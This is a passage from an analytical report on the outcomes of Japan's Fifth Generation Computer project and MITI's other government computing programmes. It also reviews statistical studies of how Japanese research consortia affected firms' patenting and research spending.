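Shapiro reread his 1982 report on the project and judged that the project had reached both of the goals he had listed then: an integrated and useful computer system, and greater prestige for Japan. He was still disappointed, because he and others who believed in logic programming had hoped that after ten years its superiority would be beyond doubt and commercial uses well on the way. ICOT's applications showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives.

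He blamed this partly on lack of time, but mostly on the "artificial setup" in which ICOT had produced the applications. Its staff wrote them to show off the technology, whereas he believed the people who need a program should develop it where they need it. He suggested that ICOT give research groups around the world about 50 grants of 10 million yen a year each. The grants would have cost 500 million yen a year, about 7 percent of the project's peak annual budget.

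Other reviewers had the same doubt. Clark believed ICOT's claims about fast software development but said they were "as yet unproven" to outsiders. Gallaire proposed that ICOT write a routine program, such as a payroll package, and compare the time and cost of building and maintaining it with those of a conventional one.

MITI's own reviewers were more easily satisfied. The official evaluation committee, whose formal title made it responsible for promoting the programme as well, began its review in November 1991 and issued interim findings in June 1992. Its final report of March 1993 contained far more numbers than the foreign reviews:

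- MGTP ran more than 200 times as fast on 256 processors as on one.
- A program that simulates the logic of electronic circuits ran 166 times as fast on 256 processors.
- ICOT wrote that simulator in about three person-months, which the committee put at less than a tenth of the effort conventional parallel programming would have needed.
- The first version of the part of the legal system that does the reasoning took about nine person-months and 4,500 lines of code.

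The first two results show that ICOT's programmers could keep hundreds of processors busy on irregular problems, which few people could do in 1992. Stickel noted that a 256-processor machine solved an open mathematical problem in three hours, while a single processor of the same power would have needed a month. But as Warren pointed out, a program can use its processors well and still be slower than a better program on another machine. The committee claimed that MGTP was 400 to 1,000 times as fast as well-regarded provers on workstations, though it attributed part of the speedup to improvements in the method of proof. The figures for programming effort are weaker evidence, because ICOT's engineers knew KL1 better than anyone else.

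The committee also scored some targets generously. It counted the special machine in the original plan for storing and searching knowledge as achieved because the parallel inference machines had file systems. It conceded that ICOT had never built the planned speech and image interfaces, but said the underlying research had proved useful elsewhere. It also admitted that many problems had to be solved before anyone could build full practical systems. Even so, it concluded that the project had set a model for Japanese national projects. Yuji Yamadori of JIPDEC, the body that had drawn up the original plan, was more cautious. In an article that Kahaner reprinted, he wrote that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

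An American panel examined ICOT as part of a wider survey of Japanese work on programs that reason from stored expertise. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, who had co-written a 1983 book warning Americans about the Japanese plan, led the survey with Robert Engelmore and five others. *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1994) covers 19 sites. The US National Science Foundation and the Defense Department's research agency sponsored the work, so the panel did not depend on MITI's money, although it sent its draft to its Japanese hosts for review before publishing in May 1993. The panel visited in March 1992, and the Japanese committee reported considerable technical progress after June of that year. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) then evaluated the project itself separately in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*.

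### Was it supposed to produce products?

Bibel noted that the verdict depended on who was judging. An accountant would check the results against the targets in the 1981 plan, and a journalist would compare them with what the public had expected. An economist would look for economic impact, and Bibel thought the project "a total failure" on that test because its impact so far was probably close to zero. He preferred a scientist's test, which compares the world after the project with the world as it would have been without it, and on that test he called the project an outstanding success. His test is reasonable for basic research, but it is the hardest of the four to apply because nobody can observe the world without the project.

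The newspapers judged the project by the other standards. Two days after the workshop, The New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" without producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. ICOT's research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, remarked in the story that critics had once called the plan reckless and now complained that it had failed to achieve such grand goals. Watkins reprints the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

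The most direct reply came from Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*. They argued that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal" and that the government had wanted to fund basic research that would benefit the whole world. They therefore asked whether the project had influenced academic research, whether other countries had gained from it, and whether it had overcome the usual reason companies neglect such research, which is that competitors can use the results without paying. They concluded that it had met its main objective. But a project could pass all three tests even if no company ever used its technology. The study was also first published by MITI's own research institute (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1995).

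The 1981 documents support them only in part. JIPDEC did promise a contribution to the world, but put it under the same heading as helping Japan "meet international competition". It said that the project would help the Japanese computer industry develop more creative technology, and that better office systems would make Japan a world pioneer in that business. It also expected fifth-generation computers to be in wide use during the 1990s, which would have required someone to sell them.

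Two other accounts fall in between. Furukawa recalled a discussion before 1982 about shifting the aim of national projects from catching up for the sake of competitiveness to contributing to world science. But he wrote at the end of the project, when its commercial results were already plain. Shapiro's 1982 report is better evidence because he wrote it before anyone knew the outcome. He wrote that the project aimed both at original research for the international community and at hardware and software suitable for the major applications of the next decade.

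So "never" is too strong. The planners wanted a stronger computer industry and expected to get it through original research rather than by designing a product for sale in 1992. Critics who looked for a successful product as soon as the project ended were applying a harsher test than the planners had set. But the planners also expected widespread use within the decade, and the project's defenders cannot fairly ignore this. Bibel added that the planners had included the grand vision for political reasons and the public had mistaken it for a list of final targets. This is probably true, although the plan included vocabulary sizes and a target rank at Go, which made the mistake easy to make.

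Treleaven valued the planning more than anything ICOT built. The planners had gathered Japan's leading experts, collected ideas from the best people abroad, reached a consensus about the future and passed it on to Japanese industry. He thought the plan was as relevant in 1992 as it was ten years earlier. As evidence, he wrote that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" would make it almost identical to the plan for MITI's next computing programme. He meant this as praise, but it also suggests that the planners could have written much the same plan around almost any promising technique.

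### How a fixed plan narrowed the choices

Warren complained that the plan fixed too much in advance for basic research, and he believed that this had prevented the changes of direction such research needs. The plan had called for continuous re-evaluation as technology changed, but the room for change disappeared.

The third stage had to produce a complete prototype that had about a thousand processors and ran at a set speed. A machine of that size takes years to design, so engineers had to start well before anyone could write serious programs for it. They were designing its processors for a particular language, so ICOT had to choose that language even earlier. Changing the language later would have meant new hardware and a missed deadline.

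The operating system came next, and large applications had to wait for it. Bibel estimated that ICOT had produced its KL1 software in about two and a half years, near the end of the project. The applications were the best test of whether the approach was worthwhile, but their results arrived long after the main decisions. According to Furukawa, the first two stages cost about 30 billion yen, more than half of the total, before work on the full prototype officially began. When Stickel wrote his report in June 1992, ICOT had only recently completed the parallel inference machines, with little chance yet to evaluate them.

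Staffing probably made this worse. As Warren understood it, ICOT could not choose most of the engineers the companies lent it. An engineer on a three-year loan who arrived in the middle of a stage had little time to argue for a different approach and then carry it out. The research leaders stayed for most of the project, but they were also the most committed to the original idea.

ICOT did make one large change when it replaced Prolog with KL1. Furukawa wrote that Prolog had a serious problem because it gave programmers no basic way to express several activities going on at once. The change came in time for ICOT to design the parallel machines around KL1. It also protected the main deliverable, since Prolog was an obstacle to the parallel computer ICOT had promised. ICOT gave up part of its original vision of reasoning to build the machine. There is no sign that it seriously considered keeping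 Prolog, the richer language, and giving up or delaying the special hardware.

MITI had planned a three-year final stage, but after a review partway through, it added a fourth year for evaluation and improvement. The extra year was useful, though a review so late could only extend work already under way.

Some reviewers disagreed that the project should have been more flexible. Bibel thought Japan's decision to keep its long-range goals unchanged was a great virtue, and asked how anyone could have demonstrated the approach without first finishing the machines and basic software. Gallaire had also kept his laboratory to one technology and recommended the same to anyone starting a new centre, because researchers learn more by looking at a problem from several related angles. Treleaven pointed out that logic had no real alternative in 1982, when he thought neural networks were still a good seven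 years away.

Gilles Kahn, who like Michard worked at INRIA, took a middle position in *FGCS Assessment*. He said that unity of purpose gives researchers a common objective and a way to measure progress, but can also lead them to pass over an important problem because it falls slightly outside that objective. He added that ten years is not very long in basic research, and that everyone had predicted the project would need longer.

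These defences are good reasons for staying with logic for ten years but much weaker ones for promising a particular kind of computer at the start, and that promise caused most of the harm. A group can study one idea for a decade and still decide each year what to build next.

### What the companies did with it

None of the reviewers found a Japanese computer maker using ICOT's technology in its main products. Gallaire had never believed in the grandest parts of the plan, but he had expected to see "actual use" of some of the technology by the end. He was disappointed that the manufacturers seemed to be gaining so little directly, especially since they had supplied the engineers and built the equipment. He wondered whether ICOT had worked hard enough to win their support, which he thought might have been difficult to get after two other Japanese computing projects, TRON and SIGMA.

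Stickel blamed the special processors for the machines' lack of commercial appeal. A company that designs a processor for one language must recover the cost from few customers, so each machine is expensive. The maker of a general-purpose processor sells far more and can spend the income on improvements, until its product competes even at tasks it is poorly suited to. Stickel was also pessimistic about the language. He had programmed in Lisp and Prolog for years and had watched industry ignore both for reasons that had little to do with technical merit.

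The same problem discouraged companies abroad. Warren's group wanted to continue working with ICOT, but the British trade ministry required industry to pay half the cost of any research it supported. Warren thought British companies were unlikely to contribute while the software ran only on custom hardware. Even if it ran on standard machines, he expected the benefits to be too distant for them.

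MITI offered the software free to anyone, but at first it was of little use without one of ICOT's own machines. According to Kahaner's summary, an early version for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning KL1 but too limited to run the large programs. Kahn warned that researchers avoid software that nobody maintains and consider a program dead if it has not changed for 18 months. The follow-on project later removed the need for special machines, but it served mainly researchers rather than the companies' customers. The two largest types of parallel inference machine are now in Tokyo's National Science Museum, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

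Nakamura and Shibuya found a better outcome for the research itself. They wrote that most government projects decline when their funding ends, but that the research that grew out of this one had become able to continue without government money. This contradicts the warning at the 1992 workshop that the results would vanish without ICOT, but it does not show that companies sold anything based on the research.

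The companies did get their engineers back. The New York Times reported that the project had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. ICOT had about 100 people at a time, and most stayed for three years, so some 350 could have passed through the institute in 11 years. A figure in the thousands would have to include people who worked on the project at the companies and universities.

Gallaire expected Japanese companies to draw heavily on these people when they began designing parallel computers. The engineers would have used what they knew about sharing work between processors, managing memory and building networks, but not KL1 or the special processors. This knowledge may well have been the project's main benefit to Japanese industry, but its influence would be very hard to trace in any company's products.

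## Japan's other government computing programmes

Some of the Fifth Generation project's problems could have come from logic programming, and others from the way MITI ran its programmes. The ministry's other computing programmes help separate these causes because they involved many of the same companies but used different technology. Between 1962 and 2001, MITI funded work on mainframes, memory chips, a supercomputer, programming tools and a successor to the Fifth Generation. The results were mixed. A common explanation is that the ministry did well when it was trying to match a rival's existing product and badly at frontier work.

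### Mainframes and IBM

In 1960 Japan's computer makers were far behind IBM, which wanted MITI's permission to send its Japanese profits home. *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) reports that, in return, IBM licensed its basic patents to the Japanese makers on equal terms and agreed to delay production in Japan, which held back its popular 1401 computer until 1963. The ministry also obstructed imports of the 1401, while government offices and national universities gave priority to Japanese machines.

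MITI first proposed a single state-sponsored company to build the country's computers, partly because the Ministry of Finance did not want to fund several firms. The computer makers refused to give up control of manufacturing and sales, and the plan collapsed. MITI then left production to the firms, subsidised joint development of large machines, and in 1961 set up a rental company, the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC), with seven of the makers.

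JECC bought computers outright from Japanese makers and rented them to customers. IBM rented out its computers, and the Japanese makers could not afford to wait years for rental income if they did the same. When a rental ended, the maker had to buy the machine back at its remaining book value, so it still bore a loss if customers soon returned its computers. Ray puts the government's low-interest loans to JECC at $2 billion over 20 years.

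The first joint development project, FONTAC, began in 1962 with up to 350 million yen in subsidies. Fujitsu worked on the main processor, while Oki and NEC handled the smaller processors and the input/output equipment. Ray reports that the firms worked on their own premises and barely communicated, that their parts were hard to combine, and that IBM's new System/360 made the result obsolete. The computer never went on sale. Shimamoto judges the project more favourably because the firms used what they had learned in their own products and competed harder once they knew what the others could do.

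MITI tried again in December 1966 with a five-year project to outperform IBM's System/360. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023) gives MITI's spending as 10 billion yen. Its own Electrotechnical Laboratory received 1.5 billion, and the rest went to Hitachi, NEC and a new software company. Ray says all six major makers took part, with Hitachi in the lead and Oki, Mitsubishi and Toshiba working on peripheral equipment. They met most of their objectives, but IBM brought out the System/370 and stayed well ahead. None of the project's 39 patents involved more than one company. NEC specialised in memory chips during the project, and Ray links this to its later dominance of the world memory market.

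The third attempt, the New Series project of 1972 to 1976, had far more money. Ray gives the subsidy as 70.3 billion yen, which the firms had to match. Shimamoto gives about 57 billion yen for each of three groups of firms, but that would total 171 billion, so the figure probably covers all three. MITI paired the six makers, with Fujitsu and Hitachi building the largest machines, NEC and Toshiba the medium ones, and Mitsubishi and Oki the small ones. The partners quarrelled and remained largely independent, but they produced computers that matched the System/370 at prices 15 to 20 percent lower. Japan fully opened its computer market in April 1976, and the surge in foreign machines that some had feared did not come.

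### Did the firms save the policy by resisting it?

Shimamoto argues that mainframe policy succeeded because the firms defeated MITI's first plan. He compares the policy with the YS-11, a passenger aircraft that a national company designed and sold from 1959. The aircraft manufacturers supplied parts at cost plus profit, so they had little reason to save money or find out what airlines wanted. The national company had lost 8.6 billion yen by fiscal 1969 and lost another 14.5 billion the following year. Computer makers shared some development and financing, but each had to build machines that customers would keep.

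This account of incentives is persuasive, but the two industries differed in other ways. Aircraft makers had steady military orders and treated civilian planes as a sideline. Computer makers also had protection from foreign competition. Japanese computers outsold foreign ones at home from 1968, eight years before the market fully opened, so that lead is weak evidence that competition between the firms was what mattered. The firms' survival after 1976 is better evidence, but they had just received the New Series subsidies.

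### The VLSI consortium

MITI's most admired programme dealt with chips. In 1975 rumours reached Japan that IBM was planning a "future system" based on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts many more transistors on each chip. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) says that politicians in the ruling party proposed a joint laboratory and that MITI doubted it would work. The National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* instead credits the idea to a MITI division and the Electrotechnical Laboratory. The companies disliked the idea of a joint laboratory but wanted the subsidies.

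The consortium ran from 1976 to 1980 and spent about 70 billion yen, of which 30 billion, or 43 percent, came from interest-free government loans. The National Academies' figure of 60 percent for the state's share is hard to reconcile with these amounts. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba took part, but Oki, which was in financial trouble, did not. About 100 researchers worked on common technology in a joint laboratory, while the companies did the applied work in two groups of their own. It took half a year to agree on a site for the laboratory, which was eventually housed in a wing of NEC's research centre.

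The engineers built equipment that used electron beams to draw lines one micrometre wide or less. They also learned how carbon and oxygen affect the quality of silicon. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment fell from 70 or 80 percent to about 50 percent by 1980. The joint laboratory's manager, Yasuo Tarui, said Japan had caught up with IBM and passed it in a few narrow areas. American firms complained of unfair competition, and MITI agreed to license the patents to them.

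The companies did most of this work separately. Saxonhouse (1993), in *What's All This About Japanese Technology Policy?*, estimates that the joint laboratories received only 10 to 15 percent of the budget. Toshiba, Hitachi and Fujitsu each insisted on a separate laboratory for electron-beam equipment. Sakakibara found that 16 percent of the patent applications had joint inventors from different companies, and Saxonhouse gives a lower figure for the joint laboratories' patents. The political scientist Daniel Okimoto, whom Ray quotes, thought the project mainly sped up advances the companies would probably have made anyway.

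How much the consortium sped up the five companies depends on how large the subsidy was. Saxonhouse calculates that MITI's money was no more than 3 percent of research spending in electronics and communications. Sakakibara, however, reports that the consortium's annual budget was two or three times what the companies might otherwise have spent on semiconductor research. Both can be right, because MITI concentrated a modest sum on one small field. Money on that scale could plausibly have saved the companies a year or two.

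The task also suited a consortium. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, explains that the productivity of memory-chip makers in the late 1970s depended heavily on lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern. Engineers could improve the printing equipment without worrying much about the other steps. In later chips, however, a new material could change the transistor's design, and the design in turn limited the choice of material.

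Japan set up a dozen more chip consortia from the 1990s onwards, many on the VLSI model, and Fujimura considers them inefficient. Two of them, MIRAI and Selete, worked in the same building but learned of each other's results mainly at open seminars, and ended up doing almost the same research on insulating materials. The old form of organisation no longer suited the work, even though Japan was by then behind again in some areas. Its chipmakers believed, for example, that NEC had started work on a polishing process for copper wiring a year later than Micron and Motorola and two years later than Samsung.

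### The supercomputer project

The supercomputer project began in January 1982. *Overview of scientific computing system* gives its budget as 23 billion yen and its completion date as fiscal 1989. The project's target was 10 billion arithmetic operations per second, about 20 times the speed of existing supercomputers. One group worked on the machine's design and another on its software. *Japanese project aims at supercomputer that executes 10 gflops* describes a third group's attempt to replace silicon chips with faster devices, including gallium arsenide circuits and superconducting switches called Josephson junctions. Fransman (2009), in *The High-Speed Computing System for Scientific and Technological Uses Project*, lists the approaching limits of existing components among the reasons for the project.

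The companies were already building their own supercomputers. The IPSJ Computer Museum dates Fujitsu's announcement to July 1982, Hitachi's to August 1982 and NEC's to April 1983. Such a machine takes more than six months to design, so at least Fujitsu and Hitachi must have started before the state project began. In December 1988 Fujitsu announced a commercial series with a top speed of 5 billion operations per second, half the project's target. The project did build a machine that reached the full target. Its new devices never replaced silicon in computers, but some were later used in mobile phones and satellite receivers.

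The companies cooperated poorly. When engineers from NEC and Hitachi came to a Fujitsu research site, Fujitsu barred them from the bus to the railway station in case they overheard trade secrets, and told them to stay in their rooms except to use the toilet. MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997) retells this story from a book by Scott Callon, who interviewed about 100 Japanese researchers, managers and officials. The project also required Fujitsu to give its rivals detailed information about an existing product, but Fujitsu was unwilling to do so.

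Callon (1995) concluded in *Divided Sun* that cooperation in MITI's consortia was often a public show that hid the kind of conflict between firms and ministries that Ray also found. He thought the VLSI consortium was at most a partial success, and that it had worked only because the companies were short of money and afraid of IBM. He also blamed MITI for sticking to long-term plans after the technology had moved on.

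In Callon's account, MITI had political reasons, whatever the technical case, to choose frontier research and to build special hardware for the Fifth Generation project. Once cheap Unix workstations appeared, the companies wanted to move the research to them. Officials preferred the original plan because, as Callon put it, taxpayers and the Ministry of Finance wanted "something in metal" for their yen. Frontier research also caused less trouble with Washington than a product ready for export.

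The companies' lack of interest also showed in their spending. According to Ray, MITI had expected them to match its Fifth Generation budget, but they contributed only staff, at the government's expense. At the 1992 exhibition, NEC left its logo off its own equipment. Saxonhouse writes that MITI also wanted university professors to take leading roles, but the Ministry of Education refused because it thought an academic project belonged under its own control.

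MIT Technology Review objected that Callon treats the failure of high-tech consortia as the failure of Japanese industrial policy in general. The ministry had done better with declining industries such as shipbuilding and with simpler consumer electronics. This is a fair objection to his broader conclusion, but it does not affect his findings about computing.

Shimamoto and Callon appear to disagree about rivalry between the firms. Shimamoto credits it with the success of mainframe policy, while Callon blames it for the failure of the consortia. The difference probably comes from what each project needed from the firms. In the New Series project, each company could build and sell its own computers, so rivalry gave it a reason to do the work well. The supercomputer project, like FONTAC before it, needed the firms' parts to fit together in one machine, and companies that kept secrets from each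 other were bound to do this badly.

### Software and Sigma

Ray contrasts MITI's success in hardware with its much weaker record in software. Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, describes a long run of disappointments:

- The Japan Software Company (1966 to 1972) received 2 billion yen to create a common programming language for incompatible computers, and failed completely.
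- A government agency spent 10 billion yen between 1970 and 1978 on 70 ready-made programs, many of which had only one or two users.
- The Software Module Project (1973 to 1976) gave 3 billion yen to 40 software houses, which produced little that customers wanted.
- A 7.5 billion yen project (1976 to 1981) to automate programming produced about 20 tools. Most were for an unpopular language and for a style of working that interactive terminals were replacing.

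A project on recognising patterns and Japanese characters, which ran from 1971 to 1980 on about 22 billion yen, did better. Toshiba and Fujitsu built on the work in products such as machines that read addresses for the post office. Much of this was hardware, which supports Ray's contrast. But the companies could not simply copy an American solution for recognising Japanese writing, so the project was also a modest success outside ordinary catch-up work.

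Sigma, the largest software project, ran from 1985 to 1990 with about 25 billion yen from government and industry. MITI wanted to spread good programming tools to smaller firms through standard workstations and a national network. A central office borrowed about 50 engineers from 38 companies to write the specifications, and contractors built the tools. In all, almost 200 companies took part. The workstations ran Unix, an operating system from AT&T that was already widely used, and the tools resembled those that Japan's large manufacturers had developed for themselves.

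Cusumano, writing before the Sigma project ended, expected it to help the industry because its goals were modest. But he noted that about a dozen manufacturers were writing their own versions of the operating system and most of them disliked parts of the standard. Customers could buy cheaper computers elsewhere. Ray reports that sales of the tools were negligible and that the company MITI formed to sell the project's results could not cover its costs. The tools were no better than those of the big software houses, and MITI expected manufacturers to sell Sigma in competition with their own systems.

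Sigma is a problem for the catch-up hypothesis because it aimed to standardise technology that already existed. Engineers competing with IBM's mainframes had a speed and a price to beat, and those targets changed only every few years. But programming tools kept changing while the Sigma office wrote its specifications, and buyers had no reason to wait.

### Real World Computing

MITI started the ten-year Real World Computing programme in 1992. It was meant to handle the incomplete and contradictory information people deal with every day, and it also supported work on parallel computing. Ray expected the ministry to pay about 90 percent of the cost. He gives the total as 60 million yen, almost certainly an error for 60 billion, which would be close to the cost of the Fifth Generation project.

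The planners of the Real World Computing (RWC) programme had learned from the Fifth Generation project. They funded several approaches at once, delayed choosing between them until a review partway through, and did not commit to building a prototype. They also spread the work across 54 laboratories from 16 Japanese companies, four foreign companies and a government institute, according to Computerworld's *Japan RWC project offers glimpses into IT future*.

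At the final exhibition in 2001, the organisers said 19 percent of the research was ready for the market and predicted the figure would reach 89 percent within five years. Forecasts from a programme's own officials deserve little weight, but a few results were already in products. NEC and Fujitsu had adopted SCore, software that links ordinary personal computers to work together like a supercomputer. Unlike ICOT's original software, SCore ran on commodity hardware, which users could expand as needed.

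Nakamura (2002), who worked at the ministry's own research institute, judged in *Effectiveness of Japan's government sponsored research project* that the programme's contribution was substantial compared with that of the Fifth Generation, based on citations of the programme's papers in the first six years. The programme attracted much less public attention than the Fifth Generation. Kanada (2004), who had worked on the programme for three years, complained that its website had disappeared in 2003 while the Fifth Generation's results were still online.

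### Testing the catch-up hypothesis

The catch-up hypothesis gets only part of the record right:

| Programme | What marked the target | Result | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FONTAC | an IBM mainframe | no product, some useful experience | no |
| 1966 mainframe project | IBM System/360 | most goals met, IBM still well ahead | partly |
| New Series | IBM System/370 | competitive computers | yes |
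| VLSI consortium | IBM's rumoured "future system" | Japan caught up in chip-making | yes |
| Fifth Generation | no existing product | working machines, almost no commercial use | yes |
| Supercomputer: new devices | no existing product | silicon stayed in use | yes |
| Sigma | existing Unix tools | negligible sales | no |
| Real World Computing | no existing product | a few products | mostly |
| Later chip consortia | foreign rivals, in some areas | little benefit | no, where Japan was behind |

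The two clear successes were both catch-up projects, but so were several failures. A visible target may have been necessary for these programmes to succeed commercially, but it was not enough. In both successes the target was also easy to measure, and the companies could pursue it without sharing much.

The K computer, a later project outside MITI, complicates the distinction. This supercomputer at the research institute RIKEN reached 10 million billion operations per second in November 2011, ahead of its June 2012 deadline. It ranked first in the world twice in 2011, according to the government's April 2013 evaluation. Nobody had built a faster machine, so this was frontier work by the definition used here. But its builders were making a faster version of a familiar kind of computer, and scientists already had programs to run on it. The Fifth Generation project also had a speed target, but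 ICOT had to create both its machines and most of the demand for them.

Between 1962 and 1980 MITI ran four computing programmes in succession, each in response to a new or expected IBM machine. This meets the report's definition of sustained race pressure, although the pressure came from a private company that need not have seen itself as racing Japan.

### What so few cases cannot show

The two clear successes date from the 1970s and most of the frontier projects came later, so anything else that changed around 1980 could explain the difference. Saxonhouse points to financial deregulation. When the government tightly regulated the banks, they used its support for an industry as a guide to where to lend. After deregulation, companies could raise money in other ways and needed MITI less. They had also become global businesses with large laboratories and more secrets to protect. MITI might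 therefore have done worse in the 1980s even if it had stuck to catch-up projects.

The record in software weakens this explanation a little, because MITI's software projects failed in the 1970s as well as the 1980s, under the same ministry and in the same growing economy as the successful hardware projects. But the comparison is imperfect, because protection from imports helped mainframe makers far more than small software houses.

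Private investment makes the state's contribution even harder to isolate. In 1989 the Japanese government financed less than 2 percent of private companies' research, compared with 28.4 percent in the United States. The computer makers were spending heavily from their own funds and selling to a fast-growing market, and nobody can observe how they would have done without the New Series or VLSI money. Comparing the patents of companies inside and outside the consortia gets closer to an answer, although MITI did not choose its partners at random.

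## Statistical studies of government research consortia

MITI usually set up consortia in fields that already looked promising, with firms that were already good at them. Those firms would probably have produced more inventions over the next few years anyway. An analyst who only compares their patent counts before and after will credit the consortium with growth it did not cause. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, call this selection problem probably the greatest difficulty in measuring how government support affects commercial research.

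Firms also choose whether to join consortia. Mariko Sakakibara (not the Sakakibara who studied the VLSI consortium) reports in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* that companies joined more often if they had strong research and had joined before. The same review describes the fullest list of Japanese consortia, which covers 237 government-sponsored projects between 1959 and 1992 and 1,171 participating companies.

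Economists mainly deal with selection in two ways. One is to compare members with similar firms outside the consortium, which adjusts for growth across the whole field. Suppose members go from 100 patents a year to 150, a rise of 50 percent, while outsiders go from 40 to 56, a rise of 40 percent. Members then have only about 7 percent more patents than they would have had at the outsiders' growth rate, and that is the most that can be attributed to the consortium. The other way is to compare each firm with its own record in other years, which adjusts for lasting differences in quality. Neither method helps much if a firm joined because it was about to expand in that field.

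### Firms that joined often

*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) was the first large statistical study of the Japanese programmes. It used data on firms' research spending and patents, and found that firms that joined many consortia spent more on research and were more productive at it, partly because knowledge passed between members. Sakakibara puts the gain at 4 to 8 percent more patents per dollar of research for each additional project a firm joined in a year.

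The stricter tests produced smaller estimates. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *Supplemental Materials for "Japanese Research Consortia"* (1998) reports additional results for 1983 to 1989. A comparison across firms, controlling for size, industry and year, linked participation in one more consortium to about 1.4 percent more research spending. When each firm was compared with itself, the effect on spending fell to roughly zero. The effect on American patents fell less, from 2.9 percent to 2.3 percent, although the second figure is on the edge of statistical significance.

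Comparing a firm with itself over time works well only if its participation changes, and here it changed very little. The number of consortia a firm belonged to in one year correlated at 0.97 with the number the year before. The zero result for spending therefore weakens the claim that consortia made firms spend more, but doesn't rule it out.

### Patents in the targeted fields

The 2002 study looked more closely at each consortium's goals. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched these goals to patent categories. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted the patents that members and comparable outside firms took out in those categories before, during and after each project. They had usable data on about 145 consortia from 1980 to 1992. The Fifth Generation project falls within those dates, but they give no separate result for it.

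Members and outsiders both patented more after a consortium began, but the increase was larger for members. In the simpler version of the analysis, members' patenting was about 63 percent above the common benchmark in the consortium's first year, 14 percent above it eight years later and 86 percent above it nine years later. The consortium is unlikely to have caused the first-year gap, because joint research can hardly produce so many inventions within months. Many members were probably already moving into the field.

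When Branstetter and Sakakibara compared each firm with its own record in each field, the estimated gain in American patents shrank to about 5 percent, though the gain lasted. This is the more reliable estimate. Before a typical project began, its members together filed about 1,200 Japanese patent applications a year in the targeted fields. If the 5 percent gain also applied to these applications, the consortium would have added about 60 a year.

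The dip before the ninth year is probably related to who owned the inventions. Before 1990 the government usually assigned patents from joint research to the consortium itself. A firm with a useful idea therefore had a reason to wait until the project ended and then patent the idea alone. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms did this, but they also accept that firms may simply have needed to do more research of their own before they could use what they had learned.

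Patent counts also give trivial and important inventions the same weight. Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura (2008), in *The Effect of Participation in Government Consortia on the R&D Productivity*, tried to correct for this in a study of Japanese robotics by counting each patent's claims, which define what it protects, and the later patents that cited it. Their sample covered 12 consortia, 316 firms and 13,711 patents from 1991 to 2004.

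Lechevalier and colleagues found that each additional consortium a firm joined was associated with about 2.3 percent more patent claims, or 13 percent when they left out firms that had never taken part. They found no effect on citations, though their citation data ended in 1997. The gain in claims appeared mainly after 1998, when the ministry replaced scattered projects with a more coordinated programme. To address selection bias, they used a firm's past participation to predict its current participation. The gain held when they used participation from three to five years earlier, but not from six to eight years earlier.

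Government consortia had a clearer effect in this study than research partnerships that firms arranged themselves. Some of the companies said in interviews that negotiating over who would own the results discouraged them from collaborating. A ministry may therefore be useful as a broker even when its money makes little difference.

### What made some consortia better than others

Branstetter and Sakakibara took two predictions from economic theory and built a measure for each. The first is that a firm gains from a consortium when it can use what its partners know. The second is that a firm gains much less when its partners sell the same products it does, because if research makes production cheaper for all of them, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. Firms that foresee this have less reason to put effort into the joint work.

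They measured the overlap in firms' technical knowledge by comparing their patents across fields. Suppose one firm has 30 patents in processors and 40 in memory, and another has 40 in processors and 30 in memory. Multiplying the numbers field by field and adding gives 30 × 40 + 40 × 30 = 2,400. Dividing by the product of the two portfolios' sizes (each is the square root of 30² + 40², or 50) gives 2,400 / (50 × 50) = 0.96. Scores range from 0 for firms with no field in common to 1 for firms with identical mixes. They measured rivalry by using data on 591 product markets to work out how often a firm competed with each of its partners.

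Consortia whose members were technologically closer did better in every test. In one estimate, a consortium whose closeness score was 0.21 higher, a typical difference between projects, had about 14 percent more American patents relative to its members' earlier record. Consortia whose members competed more in product markets generally did worse, but this relationship was not statistically significant in the strictest test.

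Basic research had a larger association with patenting. Managers had rated how basic or applied the results were, how ambitious the project was and how developed the industry was. Branstetter and Sakakibara combined these ratings into one score, and a typical step towards its basic end was associated with roughly a third more patents. They had ratings for only 53 consortia and could not rule out that other differences between the projects explained the result.

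Running a consortium's research centrally made no detectable difference. This result bears on ICOT because its main novelty was a shared laboratory. In the same kind of test that produced the 14 percent figure, doubling the budget was associated with only about 2 percent more patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that a consortium's design matters more than its funding. But they had to assume that each project's budget was divided equally among firms and years, and errors in that assumption could hide a real effect of funding.

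Japan's computer makers had one of the two main advantages, because they worked on similar technology and could easily use each other's ideas. They lacked the other because they sold competing machines, which fits the secrecy in the supercomputer project.

Sakakibara found that consortium members tended to spend more on their own research when their technical knowledge differed, apparently because there was more to learn. However, firms with similar technical knowledge produced more patents. The findings are compatible because spending is an input to research and patents are an output, but they give officials no simple rule for choosing members. Sakakibara and Branstetter found a similar benefit from shared technical knowledge in American consortia under the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, so that result is probably not peculiar to Japan.

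### What the participants thought

Sakakibara also surveyed senior corporate research managers whose firms had taken part in consortia. In 398 responses, they described mostly intangible benefits, such as training researchers and making the company more aware of research, and few commercial products. They judged the typical project a modest success and did not consider consortia critical to their competitive position. Sakakibara found no clear link between the presence of consortia in an industry and how competitive that industry was.

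Managers have some reason to play down government help, especially when foreign rivals are complaining about subsidies. But their answers agree with the patent studies, which found small gains using quite different evidence. They also match foreign reviewers' expectation that companies would benefit from the Fifth Generation project mainly through the experience of their returning engineers.

### Sematech and research spending

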